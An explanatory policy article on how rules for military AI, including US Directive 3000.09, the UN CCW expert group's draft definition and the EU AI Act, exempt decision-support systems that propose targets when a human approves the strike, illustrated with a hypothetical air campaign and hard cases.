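# Rules for military AI that exempt systems which do not fire the weapon

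## Where AI enters a military strike

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, schedule repairs, rehearse campaigns, plan attacks and, in some weapons, carry out the attacks. Governments have focused mostly on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human. They have given much less attention to decision-support systems, which provide people with information, predictions or recommendations for a military decision but do not themselves apply force.

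Many rules for military AI put their strictest demands on systems that attack without a human, but they exempt AI that finds, ranks or proposes targets, provided that a person makes the final decision to fire. This exemption relies on a human trigger, a requirement that a person make or approve the last decision before force is used, whether or not there is a physical trigger to pull.

How much it helps to have a human fire the weapon depends on the steps that come before, and most of those are office work. In a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense published military doctrine into a targeting cycle of four phases. Commanders set aims, their staffs identify targets and choose the means of attack, units carry out the mission, and analysts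 assess the result. NATO doctrine and the student guide of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff list six phases, mainly because they treat the choice of weapon and the commander's approval separately. In practice the phases overlap, and work often returns to earlier ones. A hypothetical air strike illustrates each phase.

### Setting the aims

Suppose rockets fall on a port city every night and a coalition decides to stop them with air strikes. Political leaders approve the campaign but set limits, including a ban on attacking a nearby dam. The commander has to turn the goal of stopping the rockets into specific tasks. Aircraft could hunt the launchers, which are moved and hidden, bomb the depots where the rockets are stored, or cut the roads between the two. The commander chooses to bomb the depots.

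In NATO, the selection of targets begins before the formal targeting process. The alliance's political council gives the commander approved sets of targets, such as air defences or supply stores, and the commander settles what kind of building people will look for before anyone looks at a particular one. Ekelhof (2018) describes this in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drawing on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

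AI has had the least to do at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that its use to support a commander's broad intent was probably more aspiration than fact, though wargaming software may influence aims indirectly. In the invented campaign, a simulation might have indicated that losing depots would hurt the enemy more than losing launchers. Ambitions are growing, however. The US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026, which Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, quotes, promises AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is military shorthand for the steps from detecting a target to destroying it.)

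### Building the target list

The staff must now find the depots. Ekelhof breaks this work into five tasks:

- **Analysis:** working out how the enemy's rocket supply functions as a system and where it is vulnerable, which can take many months.
- **Vetting:** checking that the intelligence is correct and that a building really does what the analysts think it does.
- **Validation:** asking whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law, and what would follow from leaving the building alone.
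- **Nomination:** formally proposing the building for attack.
- **Prioritization:** presenting the nominated targets to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one and so settles the final list.

All of this depends on intelligence, and armed forces collect far more of it than people can review. When Ekelhof wrote, analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the video from drones, and a single drone's feed occupied at least three technicians. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to automate some of this work, and Maven has since become a targeting platform. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it also evaluates the available weapons and presents a commander with options.

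In the invented campaign, the military uses drones, radar and intercepted phone calls to monitor a valley with four hundred buildings. A decision-support system merges the feeds, a step known as fusion. If radar detects an unfamiliar shape on a road, for instance, a camera can show that it is a truck. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three jobs such a system can do. It can describe activity, by flagging that trucks have stopped at warehouse 14 on six of the past seven nights. It can predict events, by estimating that more rockets will leave before dawn. It can also recommend action, by putting warehouse 14 at the top of the list and proposing an attack tonight. Some systems do only one of these jobs and others do all three.

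The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, is more worried about AI systems that make predictions or recommendations than about those that only describe. Its 2024 report, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, gives examples of both. One program classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Another identifies the vehicle, with 85 percent confidence, as an enemy tank that poses a threat, and recommends a strike with long-range artillery. The recommendation combines judgments about identity, danger and response that people might otherwise have made one at a time.

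Software that only describes possible targets can still influence which ones are attacked. If analysts have time to study only twenty of four hundred buildings, the order in which the software ranks them strongly affects which ones they study. A grain store that is busy at night because of the harvest may score high, while a real depot with little traffic may rank 211th and never be examined. Ekelhof argues that software which determines what data people see, or which targets reach the approved list, can be as influential as software linked directly to the weapon, and perhaps more so.

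How the software arrives at its ranking also matters. Militaries have had decision-support systems since the 1970s, and the early ones ran on hand-written decision trees (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). A rule-based program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time, and a user can check the formula. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from labelled examples. It would pick out a depot by how closely the building resembles the depots in its training data. It can handle problems too messy for hand-written rules, but the user may not be able to tell why it produced a given answer.

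Once warehouse 14 is on the list, the staff chooses a weapon and estimates the damage to the surrounding area. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, lists both tasks among the common military uses of AI decision support. The operator enters the type of bomb, the type of building and the distance to the nearest homes into a program, which returns a score for likely civilian harm. In many modern militaries, this score can determine who makes the decision, because strikes that score above a set threshold are referred to a more senior officer.

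### What the law requires of the attacker

NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, states that putting a building on a target list does not make it lawful to attack, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement. The assessment applies international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Three duties under this law recur in debates about military AI.

*Distinction* requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions in attack* are the feasible steps attackers must take to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, such as verifying the target again, using a smaller bomb or waiting until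 the street is empty.

Each duty requires a judgment based on facts that people or machines gathered earlier, such as whether warehouse 14 is a depot, who sleeps in the house next door, and how badly losing the warehouse would hurt the enemy's rocket fire. The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal determinations themselves. They may, and commonly do, use a program's output to inform those determinations, but relying on one output alone is unlikely to satisfy the law.

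### Carrying out the attack

The commander approves warehouse 14 and assigns it to the air force. Planners there repeat the earlier steps in more detail, and then the crews find the target, fix its position, track it, choose how to engage it, attack and check the effect. This planning and execution is the fifth of NATO's six phases and, as Ekelhof points out, the first in which anyone uses a weapon. The debate about autonomous weapons concentrates on this phase.

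In US operations, AI decision support helps speed up the finding and fixing of targets before a commander authorises a strike, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Suppose that at eleven at night the system reports trucks loading at warehouse 14 and proposes bringing the attack forward by five hours. An officer studies the screen for a minute and approves the change, and a pilot releases the bomb.

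An autonomous weapon would remove that minute. The coalition could load an armed drone with a technical profile of a rocket truck and send it to circle the valley road for two hours. When its sensors register a match, the drone attacks with no human step in between. People chose the type of target, the area and the time, but nobody decided to attack this particular truck.

If the drone mistakes a milk tanker for a rocket truck, it hits the tanker unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it harms no one unless a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect, and the exemption is based largely on this difference.

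Militaries and their critics often describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot attack until a person acts or approves. With a human *on the loop*, the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody takes part or can intervene once the system is active.

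These labels describe how a machine is used, and the same machine may fit more than one. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons depends partly on configuration, rules of engagement and command, so it may need to shift depending on how a system is used.

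### Assessing the result

After the attack, a drone photographs the site. Software compares the new images with earlier ones, classifies the warehouse as destroyed and records no damage to the house next door. These assessments help commanders decide whether to strike again and whether to investigate a possible breach of the law.

Damage assessments are also hard to get right from the air. Ekelhof notes that civilian harm may not be apparent without people on the ground to look for it. If a house is still standing but the blast has killed someone inside, the record of the strike will not include the death. The commander then uses the results to adjust the aims of the campaign, so an assessment that missed a death becomes part of the evidence for bombing the next warehouse in the same way.

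### One decision made of many

The officer who approved the strike on warehouse 14 formally made the decision to bomb it. By then, the commander had chosen to target depots rather than launchers, and somebody had selected the examples used to train a program to recognize depots. The program had ranked four hundred buildings, analysts had vetted the top twenty, and another program had estimated the harm to people nearby. The officer could reject warehouse 14 but could not know about the building ranked 211th. In Blanchard and Bruun's cycle, force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three.

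An essay published by E-International Relations (2022) argues more generally that a decision is the output of a process, as a dish is the output of a recipe. Changing an early ingredient changes the dish, even if the same person serves it. It is hard to measure how much of the targeting process comes before the final decision. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting, but does not vouch for the figure.

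Davidovic takes the argument furthest. She thinks fusion and intelligence analysis often explain why one target was hit and not another. Her concern is with agents built on large language models, which can choose which sensor to consult next and when to ask a person. She argues that if such an agent does the interpreting, human judgment no longer explains the outcome, even with a human present. Her claim covers a narrow class of systems, and she concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with them. The ICRC report raises a more modest worry that also applies to older software. One program may identify a threat and pass it automatically to a second that plans the attack, which passes the plan to a third that picks the weapon. An error at the start can then run through the whole sequence, with fewer people to notice it.

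An officer who has the time and information to refuse approval can still stop a bad strike, whether a program or an analyst proposed it. Machine involvement in targeting also does not necessarily remove human control. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that even weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, provided that the state follows steps like NATO's and humans keep making the critical decisions about when and how to use them. This reasoning raises a problem for the exemption because it places much of human control in the planning before an attack, where decision-support systems are mostly used.

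A state that adopts the exemption applies strict rules only to the final step of a strike. Earlier decisions made with AI fall under lighter rules, and the state relies on the person at the final step to catch errors in them.

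## What the rules cover and what they leave out

Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that most definitions of an autonomous weapon use the verbs "select" and "engage". How much a rule leaves out therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target and on whether a person or a machine made the selection.

### The US directive, word by word

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, governs how the US military develops, buys and uses weapons with autonomous functions, and is now due for a rewrite. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

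The glossary's entry for *select* describes target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A specific group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a given model. In the invented air campaign, an officer who orders an attack on three trucks under a bridge has selected those trucks. If the officer instead sends out a drone to attack any rocket truck on the valley road, the drone selects the targets, because the officer has only described what to look for. Sari describes a real weapon that already works this way, the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area, compares the radar signals it picks up with a library of hostile ones, and attacks a match without human confirmation.

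The glossary does not specify how a person must arrive at the choice, including how long they must take or how much evidence they must see. If a program puts warehouse 14 at the top of its list and an officer accepts the suggestion after a minute, then under the directive's wording a human has selected the warehouse, just as if analysts had watched it for a month.

The directive's glossary does not define *engage*, but its definition of "unintended engagement" makes the meaning fairly clear. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, so engaging a target means using force against it. A program that places a building on a target list has therefore not engaged it. The force need not be lethal, or even physical in the ordinary sense, because the directive also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic weapons.

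The phrase "without further intervention by an operator" separates the classes of weapon. The word "further" is there because a human has always intervened at least once, by activating the weapon. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it needs no other human input before it attacks. This is true even if an operator can stop it, since the definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A weapon that has to wait for a person to choose the target is not autonomous, even if the person does very little before choosing.

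### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines autonomous weapon systems and, among them, a class of *operator-supervised* systems. These can select and engage targets by themselves, but they let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

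A semi-autonomous weapon may, on its own, find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and steer to the point of impact. The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch. For these, the directive relies on the crew's tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in front of the seeker when it switches on.

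The strictest demand in the directive is a senior review, which takes place twice. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the weapon enters operational use, the vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again, with the official in charge of acquisition replacing the one in charge of research. They have to verify, among other things, that:

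- commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force;
- the weapon keeps its attacks within the time and area its users intend;
- the design and the plan for its use take account of risks to people and things that are not targets;
- testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
- someone is monitoring for changes in the surroundings or the incoming data that could make it fail.

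Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if they have no intended autonomous mode. Some weapons that the directive defines as autonomous are exempt too. An operator-supervised system does not need the review if it defends a manned base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone, and fires only at objects. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects are also exempt.

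According to Sari, the US Navy's Phalanx gun searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. A supervised Phalanx defending a ship's crew from missiles appears to fit the defensive exception. The United States therefore decides which weapons need the closest scrutiny by considering what a weapon will shoot at and whether it is defending or attacking, as well as whether a human fires it.

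The deputy secretary of defence may waive the review requirement in cases of urgent military need, although the military must now notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Weapons that skip the senior review must still follow the rest of the directive. Semi-autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests, have controls that trained operators can readily understand, undergo a legal review and allow appropriate levels of human judgment. Officials are also supposed to document, before formal development and again before use, why a weapon does not need senior approval.

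That last standard is looser than it may sound. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, since no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. The standard requires broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but it doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand.

### Systems outside the directive altogether

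The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines or unexploded ordnance. It also excludes two categories that matter more for targeting. The first is unarmed platforms, so the directive does not cover a surveillance drone that finds a building by itself, even if an armed aircraft bombs the building an hour later. The second is autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which includes decision-support software.

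The directive uses the department dictionary's definition of a weapon system. Sari quotes a similar one from a US Army regulation, which covers the weapon and the components it needs to kill, injure or destroy. A bomb's guidance unit is such a component, but on an ordinary reading the program that ranked the four hundred buildings in the valley is not, because the bomb would work just as well if an analyst had picked the warehouse from a photograph.

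The directive therefore does not cover decision support, for two reasons. First, the software is not a weapon system. Second, when an officer accepts the software's suggestion, the officer counts as having selected the target, so the weapon that hits the target can still be semi-autonomous.

### How the Red Cross and the UN group define the same weapons

In the ICRC's shorter definition, as Sari quotes it, autonomous weapons "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". The ICRC explained in 2015 that selecting a target meant searching for, detecting, identifying or tracking it, and that engaging a target meant attacking it, for instance by intercepting, damaging or destroying it.

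A third definition comes from a group of governmental experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as booby-traps and blinding lasers. The group's chair circulated successive drafts, known as the rolling text. The draft of 5 June 2026 covered weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components" if the combination could "identify, select, and engage a target" without its human operator having to intervene.

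| | US directive, 2023 | ICRC | UN draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the definition covers** | Weapon systems | Weapon systems | Lethal systems that combine weapons and "functionally integrated" components |
| **What the system does alone** | Selects and engages | Selects and engages | Identifies, selects and engages |
| **Whose intervention counts** | An operator's, after activation | Any human's | That of a human operating the system |
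| **Who can take a weapon out of the class by choosing its target** | An operator | Not specified | Anyone planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack |

The experts argued longest about the word "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that a version they debated in September 2025 had only "select and engage". The chair later restored "identify" and added a subparagraph to reassure states that feared a narrower definition, according to the disarmament group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

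Their fear was reasonable. If a definition covers only weapons that perform every function it lists, each added function can exclude some weapons. Suppose a program at headquarters identifies forty vehicles as rocket trucks and sends the list to a drone, which chooses one and attacks it. The drone has selected and engaged a target, but its owner could argue that it never identified one.

The phrase about integrated components partly closes this gap. Sari reads it to mean that a system's functions can be spread over several parts, including parts that are not weapons. On that reading, the program at headquarters could be part of the weapon system if no person stands between it and the drone. Israel found the phrase ambiguous and possibly too broad. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate was more comfortable with a later draft, which referred to components that "operate together"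 and added the words "with lethal force".

The experts kept changing the paragraph until 4 September 2026, the last day of their session. The chair then put on record how to read it, and the remarks appear in another United Nations transcript. Under that reading, the test is what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its primary function or the purpose of its design. The group had considered and rejected wording based on those two criteria.

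Like the UN reading, the US directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but it grants exemptions from senior review based on how people intend to use the weapon. A drone with a dormant ability to pick its own targets is autonomous under the UN reading. In the United States, it could skip senior review if the military intends it to attack only targets an operator has selected. Commanders would need specific approval before using it in any other way.

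### How the UN text leaves decision support out

Under an express exception in the UN draft of June 2026, a system is not a lethal autonomous weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" it will engage. The chair explained in September that a specific group is one the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system finds the members, the exception does not apply. The US directive treats specific groups and general types in nearly the same way.

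The two texts differ on who can make the choice. The directive refers to an operator, a person who operates a platform or a weapon system. In the strike on warehouse 14, that would be the pilot, who received the target from somebody else. The UN wording fits the targeting cycle better because it includes the staff and the commander who chose the warehouse earlier. It also makes the exception easier to meet, because a decision by any of these people can be enough.

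A March 2026 draft used "chooses", which the June draft replaced with "determines". Neither verb specifies how much thought the choice requires. If an officer approves the first entry on a machine's list, a state could plausibly argue that the officer has determined the target.

*Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from tools that inform a human's choice and from weapons that only deliver force to a target a human has already chosen. A strike can combine the two, as when a program proposes a warehouse, an officer approves it and a guided missile flies to it. Neither the program nor the missile is an autonomous weapon, although machines may have done everything except the approval.

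The duties apply only to systems that meet the definition. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes through the duties in the July draft of the experts' report. States would have to test lethal autonomous weapons in realistic and varied surroundings, ensure they are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and keep them under human judgment and control. The draft did not apply these duties to a program that ranks buildings for an officer.

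The ICRC supported the draft's definition and asked for two more limits. One would forbid autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because a civilian object in temporary military use may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

Both proposals would strictly limit autonomous weapons, but neither would restrict decision support. A program could still list people who fit a profile for an officer to approve as targets, even though a drone could not hunt for people who fit the same profile. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack Warehouse 14, since it is a military target only because of what the enemy keeps in it, but a program could still recommend attacking it.

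None of this is binding law yet. The experts adopted their report by consensus, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The same article reports that the treaty's members agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding.

### Four ways to be exempt

People who speak of an exemption for decision support may mean quite different arrangements.

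**Exemption by definition** means that a rule's definitions leave a system out from the start. The US directive excludes software that is not a weapon system, and the ICRC and UN definitions exclude anything that does not itself engage a target. No one has to justify the exclusion in a particular case, because the rule does not require anyone to consider the system.

**Exemption by lighter review** keeps a system under the rule but excuses it from the hardest step. Semi-autonomous weapons, the main example, skip the senior review but still need testing, training and legal review. The department should have a record of why they skipped it. An outsider who doubts the classification at least has a decision to challenge.

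**Exemption by supplier contract** comes from a company's terms of sale, which can forbid a military customer to use its model in fully autonomous weapons but allow its use for analysing intelligence or proposing targets. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over autonomous weapons, covered in a separate Congressional Research Service briefing, concerned such limits. These terms bind only the parties to the contract, who can renegotiate them. A military that dislikes the terms can also look for another supplier.

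**Exclusion from a general AI law** exempts all military AI from a statute written mainly for civilian uses. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

The European exclusion, Article 2(3), covers any AI system whose purpose is exclusively military. An autonomous drone, a program that lists targets and a program that schedules truck repairs are all equally outside the Act if they meet that condition. The exclusion does not require a human in the loop, and adding one brings no extra freedom. The other three arrangements can all treat a weapon that picks its own targets more strictly than a program that advises a person.

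The reasons for it are different too. The Act's preamble states that national security remains the responsibility of the member states, and it describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. These reasons concern who should regulate military AI and do not imply that the lawmakers thought military decision support was safe. A member state could pass strict rules for targeting software without contradicting the Act.

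The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same image-analysis program to an army and a city's police, the Act can still apply to the program because of its civilian use. Software that an army passes to the police also comes under the Act from then on.

The Act classes many programs that sort job applications as high-risk, even when a manager makes the final hiring decision. Developers must design these programs so that a person can oversee them properly, and the overseer should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. European lawmakers therefore did not treat a human's final decision as sufficient reason to leave hiring software unregulated. They made no judgment either way about air strikes, which they left to others.

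### What still applies to an exempt system

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, including those prepared with decision-support software that none of these rules cover. Its duties fall on people, particularly those who plan or decide on an attack.

The duty most relevant to targets nominated by a machine is verification. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. As Sari notes, the rule is also part of customary law, which also applies to states that have not ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

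Sari divides verification into four elements. For warehouse 14, somebody must gather information about the building, assess how reliable that information is, judge whether the facts make the warehouse a military objective in law, and establish that the building about to be hit is the one the facts describe. A program may help with the first two elements, and perhaps the last. But an officer who knows only that the warehouse scored 0.93 has little basis for judging whether the information behind the score is sound.

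Verification also has to come before the proportionality judgment, because that judgment assumes the target is military. If the warehouse is really a grain store, a careful estimate of the harm to the house next door does not make the attack lawful.

Article 57 also requires attackers who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. A program that ranks depots only by military value does not give planners enough information to make that comparison, so they would have to find out separately whether a lower-ranked depot is farther from civilians.

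Besides the law, general departmental policy continues to apply. The US defence department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and these concern its AI capabilities in general, not only those in weapons. The directive restates them:

- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
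- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and they can audit its methods and data sources.
- **Reliable:** each capability has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves.

The principles set practical requirements for the program that ranked the valley's buildings. Its developers should know which depots they trained it on. They should have tested it for finding depots in farming country if the military means to use it there, and analysts should be able to turn it off when the harvest begins to confuse it. Following the principles would deal with many of the same faults as the senior review.

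The review specifies which officials must approve an autonomous weapon and what they must verify before anyone can use it. The principles are much less specific about who must do what, and when. They contain no list of required checks and do not name anyone who must sign. The law of armed conflict is far more demanding, but its duty to verify applies to each attack, when the software is already in use and the officer may have a minute to decide.

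## Hard cases for the line between advising and firing

Some weapons and programs are hard to classify because they mix advising with attacking. The table applies the US directive and the UN expert group's 2026 draft to seven cases, some real and some simplified, to test whether their definitions put the strictest rules on the most dangerous systems.

| Case | Who counts as selecting the target | What carries out the attack | US directive | UN draft |
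|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rifle sight that times the shot** | Soldier | Rifle, when the computer allows it | Semi-autonomous | Not covered |
| **Drone that loses its link** | Operator | Drone | Semi-autonomous, if it keeps to the chosen target | Not covered, on the same condition |
| **One click for fifty targets** | Officer, probably | Aircraft or drones | List software outside the directive, weapons semi-autonomous | Probably not covered |
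| **Strike unless vetoed** | Machine | Machine | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Covered |
| **Software assigning targets to drones** | Software, if nobody approves the targets | Drones | Unclear | Probably covered |
| **AI agents that draft the order** | Officer who signs it | Aircraft or drones | Agents outside the directive, weapons semi-autonomous | Probably not covered |
| **Close-defence gun in automatic mode** | Gun | Gun | Autonomous, but usually excused from senior review | Covered |

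### A rifle sight that times the shot

In 2023 the British Army ordered 225 SMASH sights, which help soldiers shoot down small drones with ordinary rifles. The software finds a target, draws a box around it and lets the rifle fire only when the shot is lined up to hit, according to the British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army’s close combat soldiers*. The defence publication Janes reports that the soldier selects and locks on to a target with a switch on the weapon. The soldier then holds down the trigger until the computer releases the shot, according to Defense Mirror's *Never Miss a Target* (2020).

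In a self-aiming rifle, a computer controls the exact moment of firing, but the rifle will not work until a human has selected the target, according to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026). The Department of Defense lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform, provided that the operator keeps control over the choice of target. The rifle would be a problem if the exemption depended instead on who performs the last physical act.

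This classification fits the danger because the soldier is looking at the target, chose it moments ago, and can let go of the trigger if someone steps in the way. The risk would be different if the software also chose which of several boxed objects to shoot.

### A drone that loses its link

Suppose an operator watching the valley road marks one rocket truck. The drone begins its dive, jamming cuts its link to the operator, and the software keeps the truck in view and completes the attack. The operator selected the target and the drone engaged it, so neither definition treats the drone as autonomous.

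Many older missiles work in much the same way. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the US directive, described one in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot fires at what appears to be an enemy radar, and after some distance the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, even though the radar might be on the roof of a school. According to an article in Just Security, a standard of human control that rules out homing weapons used by every major military almost certainly fails to capture what is new about autonomous weapons.

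The case is harder if the drone loses the truck as well as the link. If the truck drives under a bridge and a similar one comes out, the software may follow the second truck by mistake. But if engineers have programmed it to look for any rocket truck, the drone is now selecting targets. The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost communications would attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected.

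The 2023 version dropped that sentence. The new definitions lead to much the same result, because they class a drone intended to find a replacement target as autonomous, but the old wording gave engineers a specific behaviour to build and test. A 2021 UN report on Libya, quoted in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, described weapons programmed to attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

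Even when the drone keeps to the chosen truck, the risk grows with the time between the operator's choice and the impact. A family has far more time to walk up to the truck during forty minutes of circling than during a ten-second dive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* places a drone outside the autonomous class if a person designated its target, even if the drone waits for the right moment to strike. The directive does require semi-autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area commanders intend, so the delay can matter in testing, although it does not affect how the drone is classified.

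### Fifty targets and one click

Suppose the program that ranked the valley's four hundred buildings puts fifty on a target list, and an officer clicks "approve all". The officer has probably selected the targets under both texts. Some doubt remains because the directive's examples of a specific group, such as a flight of aircraft or a flotilla, are ones an operator can recognise as a unit, while fifty scattered buildings may have nothing in common except being on the list.

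Suppose the officer instead orders armed drones to attack every building that scores above 0.9. The officer has chosen only a category of target, so the drones and the scoring program would together be an autonomous weapon on the chair's reading in the United Nations transcript. If the program first displays the fifty buildings that scored above 0.9 and the officer approves them all with one click, the system is probably exempt, even though the drones hit the same buildings on the same evidence.

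An officer who must click to approve a program's target list of fifty buildings has a chance to read it first, but ten minutes allows only twelve seconds per building. If the program is right 90 percent of the time, the list will contain five mistakes on average, which the officer must find or approve with the rest. The law still requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify each target, but the program counts as advisory whether the officer checks all fifty buildings or none, so the line between advising and firing is a poor guide to the danger here.

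### A strike that goes ahead unless someone objects

In another design, a program picks a target and a drone attacks it after fifteen seconds unless the operator presses "stop". The machine selects and engages the target, so the drone is autonomous under both definitions. The United States requires senior review of such a drone unless an exception for defensive or non-lethal weapons applies. *Warfare* also counts a sentry gun as autonomous even if a commander can switch it off, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself once it is on.

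A drone that attacks unless its operator presses "stop" within fifteen seconds becomes semi-autonomous if the designers replace that button with an "approve" button. An attentive operator would see the same picture and have the same time to decide with either button. But if the operator does nothing, perhaps because of another alarm or a jammed link, only the drone with the "stop" button attacks. This is a good reason to regulate the "stop" design more strictly, although the "approve" design may still be unsafe, since a hurried operator might press "approve" every time.

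US targeting principles approved in April 2026 anticipate a shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

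An article in War on the Rocks suggests abandoning terms like "human in the loop", because they imply continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. It would instead emphasise the judgment of the people who authorise force before a weapon is deployed. For the drone with a veto, that would mean focusing more on what the commander knew when switching it on than on whether fifteen seconds is long enough.

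### Software that commands many drones

A program at headquarters might assign targets to forty drones circling a valley. If a commander has approved forty particular trucks, the program only matches drones to trucks. If the enemy shoots down a drone, the program can send another, and the commander will still have chosen the targets. But if the program adds trucks as cameras find them and sends drones without anyone's approval, it is selecting the targets.

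The US directive does not clearly say how to classify that second arrangement. Each drone attacks a target it has been given, so its owner could argue that the drone does not select anything. The program selects the targets but does not fire, so it may not be a weapon system. The drones are not clearly semi-autonomous either, because the directive requires an operator to select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets and defines an operator as a person.

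The UN draft handles this better because it covers weapons and technological components that work as one system. An earlier version, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), also said that a system stays in the class even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, so a commander who told the program to look for "rocket trucks on this road" would not have taken it out of the class.

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call on the United States to close the gap in its own definition. They argue that targeting software is itself the weapon system. The directive's test concerns what a system does and whether a human intervenes, regardless of what the system is made of, but people apply it to the object that delivers the force, such as a drone or a missile. If software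 fuses the sensor feeds, chooses the targets and decides when to strike, Bondar and Mande contend, then it is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense.

Bondar and Mande's evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A strike by a single small drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator and a commander. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types. Bondar and Mande think only software can coordinate drones at that scale, and they predict that it will soon select and engage targets without a human in the loop.

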